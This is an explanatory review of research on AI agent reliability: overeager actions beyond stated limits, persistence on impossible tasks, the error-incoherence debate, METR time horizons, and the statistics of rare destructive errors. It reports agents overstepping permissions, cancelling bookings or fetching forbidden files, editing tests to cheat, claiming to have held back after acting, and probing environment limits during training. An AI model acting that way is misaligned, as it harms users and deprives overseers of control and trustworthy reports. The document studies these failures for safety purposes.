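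Qu and colleagues ran 76 such scenarios twice, once with a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch and once without it. Removing the paragraph raised the share of overeager runs from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. So the agents could respect a stated limit, but were more likely to overstep one they had to infer. The 76 scenarios were a hand-built pilot, and the researchers treat the difference as an upper bound. In a broader set that also varied the wording and the files, the effect of removing the paragraph on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

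The program running the model made a larger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which the researchers ran without its permission prompts, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless coding tasks, and the rate varied nearly twelvefold across combinations of program and model. Its method steers testing towards the scenarios that most often produce overeager actions, so the overall rate is higher than a random sample of the same scenarios would give.

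### Carrying on with an impossible task

Some tasks are impossible because a tool is missing or two requirements conflict. The agent should stop and say so, but it may already have taken an irreversible step. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which would have left the customer with neither the old booking nor a new one.

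Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models did the right thing in 81% of the sound tasks and 59% of the faulty ones.

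Agents held back about as often when a task would change something (63%) as when it only asked for information (62%). When a problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had read the evidence in a tool's output. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the faulty tasks, agents acted and then claimed to have held back, which could keep a user from trying to undo the damage. Each model tried each task once, so the results don't show whether an agent would fail the same task every time.

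In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing essential tools. To identify these tools, they had three strong models solve tasks from four public test sets and noted which tools appeared in every successful run. Removing them produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. The researchers instructed each agent to judge first whether the task was feasible and to give a stop signal if it wasn't. Nine models went ahead anyway in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases.

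Continuing without the necessary tools was not always dangerous. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which an agent did so and still answered correctly. In 91 of them the agent had called no tools at all, possibly because the model had seen the public test data in training. An invented or remembered answer can mislead a user, but it doesn't delete anything. The study is better evidence that agents fail to recognise impossible tasks than that they do damage when they continue.

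Separating planning from execution helped. When Qwen3.5-122B wrote a plan and another model carried it out, the pair wrongly continued in as few as 2.6% of cases, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the planner has to list the tools it needs before the other model acts, which reveals any missing tools early.

Agents may also carry on because they have no accepted way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. The instructions told the agent to stop if it found faulty tests, but the program kept returning failed attempts for another try. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the harder tasks. When the researchers let the agent end the run by flagging it for a human,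 the rate dropped to 9%. For o3, an older OpenAI model, it fell from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) points out that Zhong and colleagues did not record GPT-5's exits as a separate outcome. It is therefore unclear whether the model used the exit whenever it would otherwise have cheated. Having the option may also have made it less inclined to cheat in the runs it continued.

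Bouke audited 22 reported incidents in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to. In six, the task was impossible within those limits, and in 13 the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. All but one of the 22 come from tests, training or internal use, so they are a poor guide to ordinary customers' agents. Whether an agent stops also depends partly on whether its environment allows it to. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a configuration error made the abort command fail, and it tried seven more times.

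### Is overeager action a mild misalignment?

Developers and researchers disagree about what to call this behaviour. Anthropic lists overeager action and honest mistakes separately from misaligned models. It describes a misaligned model as one that pursues a goal of its own, and says it does not currently see this in practice. On this view, the agent is trying to help but misjudges how far its authority extends.

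Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* calls current models misaligned because they are not doing what their developers want, though it does not attribute this to a coherent hidden goal. Drawing mostly on the author's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it describes models that oversell unfinished work, hide problems and cheat on difficult tasks. He suspects that overeager action has a similar cause. When a task is hard to check, training may reward a model for appearing to succeed, which would teach it to put apparent success ahead of other instructions.

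There is some evidence that training plays a part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among four patterns of misalignment behind a serious security incident. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent during one training run, and that training then reinforced them. The incident involved deliberate evasion of controls, unlike the accidents discussed here, but a habit of never giving up could contribute to both.

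To test whether an agent did damage without a bad goal, an investigator can rerun the task with the relevant facts stated plainly and any lost instructions restored. If the agent no longer takes the harmful action, it was acting on a mistake and not a bad goal. If it still takes the action, it has a disposition to override limits, whatever the origin of that disposition. An erratic agent needs many reruns, because one that does harm in 10% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of completing ten reruns without harm. It takes 29 harmless reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

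False beliefs and wrong parameter values pass this test almost by definition. An agent that means to clear the test database has no reason to empty production once it knows which is which, and one that means to refund $50 has no reason to send $5,000. But it is hard to establish that the agent held the false belief. In *AgentAbstain*, 74% of late failures occurred with the evidence already in the record, so the agents either overlooked it or disregarded it. Restating the fact just before the action would help to distinguish the two.

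Lost instructions pass on the best evidence available, since restoring the prohibitions cut violations from 62% to zero.

The evidence on agents that improvise around obstacles is mixed. In Qu and colleagues' scenarios, most overeager actions disappeared when the prompt stated the limits, which supports Anthropic's description. But that description doesn't fit the three models that fetched a file from outside the laboratory, because they did so in nearly every run even though they could read the rule against it.

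GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the impossible tasks even though it could see the specification, the contradictory tests and an instruction to stop, so "plain mistake" is too weak a description. But the cheating largely disappeared when the model had a way to exit the task, which should not happen if it were consistently pursuing a misaligned goal. A learned habit of finishing tasks, which some situations trigger and others don't, fits these results better.

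Labeling databases more clearly and keeping prohibitions in summaries can prevent mistakes, but neither would have stopped the agents that read the rule and broke it. Preventing that behavior requires different training, a usable way for the agent to stop, or permissions that make the forbidden action impossible.

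## Do more capable models fail less erratically?

There is strong evidence that more capable models make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. The evidence is mixed on whether their remaining mistakes become more predictable, with patterns that users could learn, and there is little evidence on how severe the worst ones are.

### The hot mess hypothesis

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. This challenges many arguments about dangerous AI, which assume that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who later worked on the paper by Hägele and colleagues, argued that people are the cleverest animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. He added that when language models misbehave, their behaviour depends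 on small details, such as the wording of the prompt, and they almost never seem to be pursuing a different goal.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Some wrote lists of AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five subjects ranked the entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. On average, they judged the smarter creatures, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. They also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

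The survey measured opinions, and the subjects disagreed widely about coherence, although they mostly agreed about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the result suggestive, but says another explanation is that people may understand less of what a clever animal does, so a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone without being so. The instructions also combined two questions, how well an entity's behaviour fits a single goal and how far it undermines itself. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a later critique by the forum writer RobertM, suggested that this is why a thermostat comes out as more coherent than Google. Google can lack a thermostat's single, simple aim without working against itself.

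An agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If its ability grows tenfold while that share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. In symbols, their division of error into bias and variance is:

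error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

One way to calculate these is with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between an answer and the correct one. Suppose a question has three options and the first is correct. A model picks the first in 70% of its runs, the second in 20% and the third in 10%. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0).

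- Squared bias is the squared distance between the average answer and the correct one: 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14.
- Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the average answer, which works out as 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46.
- The total error is 0.60, so error-incoherence is 0.46 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.77.

For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the Brier score, but both showed the same trends.

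They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs bugs in real software. They collected 30 answers to each exam question by asking it three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. On SWE-bench, they ran each model 30 times on 500 bugs and recorded which of the software's tests the repaired code passed. These were the models of summer 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on 2026 models.

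To test how far averaging reduces variance, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.46 to 0.046 and error-incoherence from 0.77 to about 0.25. For irreversible actions, several copies of a model could vote before one of them acts.

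### Errors scatter more in longer runs

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting, and they call this their most robust finding.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers compared runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench when they grouped runs by number of actions. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to find and correct its mistakes.

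The comparison within questions doesn't rule out that longer runs give more varied answers because of how the question works, rather than because the model loses track of its reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. Under either explanation, an unusually long run is a warning that another attempt might end differently. But if the variation comes from the question, forcing an agent to be brief might not make it more consistent.

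Agents that work in business software show a similar pattern. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), scores varied most between runs on complex tasks that involved several applications and least on simple operations in a single application. On a task about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. According to the paper, more decisions give an early difference between runs more chances to grow. But a third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs of the same task, so models can also fail consistently on complex tasks.

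### Larger models give mixed results

To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions.

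Variance's share of the error rose more clearly with model size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. In the test, each model followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger models did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

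This result is weak evidence about repeated runs of the same task. The small models always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points. The smallest models also got stuck partway, which reduced their variance. The task, imitating a known program, is also far simpler than managing a company's database.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Among all possible systems that change over time, those that steadily optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare, so producing one takes a lot of training. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces them anyway. The reply is convincing, because rarity shows only that coherence requires training, not that training will fail. A second argument in the paper applies more directly to agents. Small variations accumulate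 over a series of actions unless something corrects them, and correction is often impossible when the actions are irreversible.

### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM objects that the paper emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, even though error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The paper illustrates its claim about larger systems with the exam questions, the artificial task and the 2023 survey. Discounting the survey and the artificial task leaves a mixed result. The data fit the more modest claim in the revised online summary by Hägele and colleagues, that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent and that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce it.

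The critique also objects to the word "incoherence", because in ordinary English an incoherent agent cannot carry out a plan. The paper's ratio measures only the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so an excellent model with tiny errors can score close to 1, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. One of the paper's authors, replying below the critique, agreed that the term was confusing and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

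The same reply distinguishes this measure from how few errors a model makes and how consistent its errors are within a single run, two other kinds of coherence that the paper did not study. The second distinction could matter for accidents. An agent might misunderstand its task differently each time but act methodically on each misunderstanding until the run ends. Its errors would vary widely between runs, yet it could do a lot of organised damage in any one of them.

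Another participant in the discussion defended the paper's reasoning, arguing that a capable system pursuing a wrong goal has little reason to vary its behaviour, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. But they called the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. This seems fair, since the paper tested models on exams and bug repairs, where a system with a hidden aim might behave normally.

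A more basic limitation is that the ratio cannot distinguish between causes of rare accidents. On a single task with two outcomes, right and wrong, an error probability of p gives a squared bias of 2p² and a variance of 2p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that destroys data in one run out of 1,000 therefore scores 0.999 whether it mistyped a path, misread an unusual error message that the server sends once in 1,000 requests, or did the damage deliberately but rarely to avoid notice. An agent that always enters dollars as cents scores 0, although it has no bad goal.

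The ratio tells more about a set of tasks, because it shows whether errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks many times:

| Agent | Behaviour | Overall error rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails each task 30% of the time | 30% | 0.70 |
| B | Fails each task 2% of the time | 2% | 0.98 |
| C | Always fails the same two tasks | 2% | 0 |

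Agents B and C are equally accurate and much better than A. But a user can learn not to give C the two tasks it does badly, whereas B could fail at any of the 100. If A improved until it behaved like B, its error-incoherence would rise even though it had become safer on every task.

### Reliability over two years of models

The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues includes newer models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance between runs, so the score falls as the variance rises. Unlike error-incoherence, the score doesn't divide that variance by the total error.

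The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

They combined consistency with robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the combined score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier.

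The components improved unevenly. Recent models estimate better how often they are right overall, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some have become worse. An agent must recognise that it is likely to fail to ask for help at the right moment. Most models coped well with the simulated technical faults, but many did worse when a user reworded a request. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

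Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also be part of the reason, because it gives steady failure the same high score as steady success. A model that succeeds on a task 10% of the time has a consistency of 0.64. If its success rate rises to 50%, its consistency falls to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. A more capable model may therefore look erratic on tasks that a weaker one cannot do.

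The researchers also consider the objection that models will become reliable anyway as they improve. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because testers introduce harder tasks as models master the old ones. The same is likely to happen outside the laboratory if companies give better agents harder work.

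The study used only two sets of tasks and one agent program for each, and five runs are few for judging consistency. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average by chance.

### How newer models behave when conditions worsen

Later studies ran each task only a few times, but they cover models that neither Hägele's nor Rabanser's team tested. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions of them with added difficulties. The five models that did best on the clean tasks solved 92.9% of them on average, but only 46.3% of the difficult versions. Performance on the clean tasks was also a poor guide to how models ranked on the difficult versions, where GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth to first.

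The study also separates consistent failures from erratic ones for 13 models that attempted every task four times. It counts a "capability loss" when a model can no longer solve a task in any attempt, and a "reliability loss" when it solves the task in some attempts but not all. All 13 models had more capability losses than reliability losses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of the difficult versions even when given four attempts. This suggests that strong models often fail consistently when conditions worsen, though four attempts are too few to show this for any one task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all four about two-thirds of the time.

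*Claw-Eval* (2026) found nearly the opposite. It gave each tool call up to a 60% chance of returning an error message or responding slowly. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it solved all three times dropped sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model in the test, the gap between the two shares grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

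The two results are compatible if they reflect different kinds of difficulty. Random tool failures differ from run to run, so an agent may encounter them at a harmless point in one attempt and a critical point in the next, while a constant difficulty can make it fail every time. Erratic results can therefore come from the environment as well as the model, and a company could prevent some of them by repairing its tools.

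Agents can also become more consistent without a better model. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) added instructions and blocks on certain actions at points where agents had failed before, without changing the model or the user's request. They ran each of 87 command-line tasks twice. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.4% of the tasks both times without the additions and 73.6% with them, while the share it solved at least once changed by only 1.2 percentage points. The additions therefore mostly helped it repeat successes it could already achieve. Without them, the weaker Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 solved 55.2% and 50.6% of the tasks both times, so on this measure the stronger model was also more dependable. Agarwal and Jain work for the company Failproof AI, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

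### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The research nonprofit METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time. A 50% horizon of five hours means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed four times out of five.

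Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
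| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon for all six models. METR reports that the two have grown at similar rates, and according to Metavert, METR currently estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days. So newer models fail less often on tasks of a fixed length, but developers who use each new model for proportionally longer tasks would see about the same failure rate as before.

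Even 80% success is far too low for an agent that can delete a company's records. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The table allows a rough estimate. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the early Claude Mythos Preview would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person three or four minutes. Each doubling of the horizon would cut the odds of failure on a given task by a little over 40%, so getting from a 20% failure rate to 0.1% would take about ten doublings, or three and a half years at the recent pace. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and some mistakes, such as a wrong file path, may have little to do with task length.

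A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always passes with tasks that it always fails. Of the tasks close to its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always passed roughly a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure was therefore consistent, and users could in principle learn which tasks it fails. METR runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 74% chance of passing all six, so some of the tasks GPT-5 passed every time may be ones it would occasionally fail.

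Cheating has since made the horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. R&D World reported that the model's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Less obvious cheating can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

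### Error rate, error type and severity

A falling error rate reduces harm only if the remaining errors don't become correspondingly worse. Suppose an older agent fails at 20% of its tasks and destroys data in 1% of those failures. A newer one fails at only 5%, but destroys data in 4% of its failures. The newer agent is far more accurate, yet both destroy data in two of every 1,000 tasks. The newer agent's errors could be steady or erratic at these same rates. It might always destroy data on the same unusual task, or be equally likely to do so on any task.

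Some evidence suggests that the kinds of failure change as models improve. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, sorts failed runs by what went wrong. Weak models often ran out of permitted steps, which accounted for up to 43% of failures (for EuroLLM-9B). Strong models more often finished the task with a wrong result. A run that stops early may leave work undone, whereas one that finishes wrongly may leave a mistake that nobody notices. Unwanted changes to other data made up a substantial share of failures for all the agents, but strong models fail less often, so they may still make fewer such changes overall.

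In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), more capable models were generally safer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged between 71 and 75 out of 100, compared with 63 to 68 for the weakest two of the six models. Even the best combination of model and software failed about a quarter of the scenarios. Each model's mix of failures changed by less than three percentage points across three agent frameworks, so a developer may be able to predict what kinds of mistake a model will make, but not when. This stability may not extend to every agent program, since Qu and colleagues found large differences between programs.

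The most direct evidence on severity comes from the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check each run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and ways around company policy, and grade each violation's severity as low, medium or high. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and each provider's most capable model complied best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all the models. High-severity violations were rare but still occurred.

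These tests are too small to establish how rare such violations are. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. An agent that did serious harm once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 without doing any. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without serious harm, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

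## How do rare errors add up across many actions and agents?

Even an error rate too low for ordinary tests to detect can make an accident almost certain if an agent acts often enough.

### From one action to 50,000

Suppose that each of an agent's actions has the same small chance p of destroying something, and that an error in one action doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. One action goes well with probability 1 − p, and n actions all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one destructive error is therefore:

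1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.0001 (one in 10,000) and n is 50,000, the chance of at least one error is about 99.3%. This value of p is only illustrative, because the real one cannot be estimated from incident records. An agent that takes 50 actions a day would need nearly three years to reach 50,000 actions, but 1,000 such agents would reach that total in a day.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, derives the same formula for software that controls aircraft and simplifies it to 1 − exp(−np), which is accurate when p is small and n is large. The product np is the expected number of errors, which is five in this case. The chance of at least one error passes 50% after about 6,900 actions. Keeping it below 1% over all 50,000 actions would require an error rate of about one in five million.

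Some actions are riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by multiplying together each response's chance of being harmless. If 49,990 actions are safe and ten each have a 50% chance of disaster, the average p is also 0.0001, and the chance of at least one disaster is 99.9%. The total risk is about the same as before, but a firm that could identify the ten dangerous actions could remove all of it by having a person carry them out.

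### Runs that can end early

The formula assumes that the agent keeps acting. A real run ends when the agent finishes or gives up, which removes the chance of a later error. Bouke models this with competing hazards, a statistical method for processes that several different events can end. A run consists of attempts, up to a budget of K. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

- The agent completes the task within its limits (chance s).
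- The agent stops safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or handing it to a person (chance g).
- The agent causes an out-of-scope effect, meaning a change it had no authority to make (chance e).

If none of these happens, the agent tries again. Bouke splits the third chance into two factors, e = ab, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and b, the boundary yield, is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. If 10% of an agent's attempts are out of scope and its permissions block 90% of those, e is 0.01. Halving either factor halves e. The developer mostly influences a, and whoever sets the permissions mostly influences b.

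Let h be the total chance that an attempt ends the run, so h = s + g + e. An out-of-scope effect can happen on the third attempt only if the first two didn't end the run. Adding up the attempts gives the chance of such an effect within the budget:

F(K) = e₁ + (1 − h₁)e₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)e₃ + … up to attempt K

If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, this becomes:

F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

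Bouke compares two agents that each have ten attempts at a task and never stop safely. On each attempt, the first agent has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect. For the second agent, each chance is 10%. Over ten attempts, the chance of an out-of-scope effect is about 9% for the first agent (Bouke prints 9.2%) and 44.6% for the second. The first agent's risk is lower because it usually runs out of attempts before either outcome occurs. With unlimited attempts, the risk would be 50% for both agents, because the two outcomes are equally likely on each attempt.

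The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

With a tolerance of 5%, the first agent may make five attempts and the second none. If the tolerance is at least e ÷ h, any number of attempts is acceptable.

Safe stopping matters most when a task is impossible. If an agent cannot finish, never stops trying, and has a 1% chance per attempt of causing an out-of-scope effect, it will cause at least one such effect in 63% of runs with 100 attempts. If it also had a 19% chance per attempt of stopping safely, the risk could never exceed 5%, however many attempts it was allowed.

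These results depend on the chances staying constant, but an agent that knows it is running out of attempts may behave differently. The model also leaves out accidents within an agent's authority, such as refunding the right customer the wrong amount.

Bouke audited the reports of the 22 incidents mentioned earlier and 102 evaluations to see whether they recorded the data needed to estimate the model. Of the evaluations, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. In 79, an agent that ran out of attempts was counted as having failed. None of the evaluations released everything needed to estimate the full model. Out-of-scope effects occurred in 20 of the 22 incidents, but this doesn't measure how often boundaries fail, because the reports seldom mention blocked attempts. The audit also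 required judgment. A second reader independently checked whether the task in each incident had been possible and agreed with the first reading in only 55% of cases.

### Average loss and ruin

Suppose one agent makes an error in 10% of its tasks, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and another makes an error in 0.1% of its tasks, causing 10,000 units. The first causes 0.1 units of harm per task on average and the second causes 10, a hundred times as much. But in a trial of 100 tasks, the second agent has a 90% chance of making no errors, while the first will probably make about ten. A firm that chose between them based on the trial would usually pick the more harmful one.

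Even a correct average can mislead when a single loss can destroy a firm, because later gains can't make up for it. Suppose many firms use agents to grow by 20% a year, and each has a 5% chance every year of being destroyed by an agent's error. Their average value, counting destroyed firms as zero, grows by 14% a year and reaches about 51 times its starting level after 30 years. By then about 79% of the firms have been destroyed, and the whole average comes from the survivors, which have each grown 237-fold.

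If the yearly chance of ruin stays constant, however small, ruin is certain in the long run, but not if the chance falls fast enough. A chance that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to less than 2% over all time. Repair can also keep a loss from being ruinous, as it did for PocketOS when its hosting company recovered the database.

An investor who owns shares in all the firms could still earn the average return, and an insurer could cover the few that fail each year. Both depend on the firms failing at different times.

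### What a clean test record can show

An agent that completes n trials without a failure may still fail sometimes. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which the agent would have only a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n.

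Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that the drug may still cause that side effect. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of how often agents do damage, uses the rule to set its sample size. Showing that the damage rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without damage, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An agent with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would still almost certainly make a destructive error within 50,000 actions.

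*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean test record favours one harm rate over another twice as large. A clean record on 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 14 to 1, but one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1. For rates around one in 100,000, it barely helps to distinguish a rate from its double. Even a large, clean test is therefore poor evidence against very rare failures, though it is good evidence against common ones.

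Testers can learn more from each trial by choosing situations in which safe and dangerous agents behave very differently. In an invented example, Kaur supposes that a test procedure triggers harm 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in a safe one. One harmless result then provides as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 harmless results from ordinary prompts, if the dangerous model causes harm on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000. For accidents, this favours recreating the conditions of known incidents over repeating routine tasks. Such tests show how an agent responds to a hazard, but not how often it will encounter one.

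Another alternative to counting failures, from Jones and colleagues, is to estimate the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not done so yet, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. In 86% of their tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They tested older Claude models for dangerous chemical instructions and power-seeking, so the method still needs testing on accidental deletions and payments.

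When a disaster requires several steps, its probability depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this for dangerous capabilities, but the arithmetic also applies to accidents that require several protections to fail in turn. Suppose there are four protections, and each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking the next one. If someone restores all four after every unsuccessful attempt, the chance that all of them fail within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If broken protections stay broken, as when a backup stopped working months ago and nobody has checked it, the chance is 1.8%.

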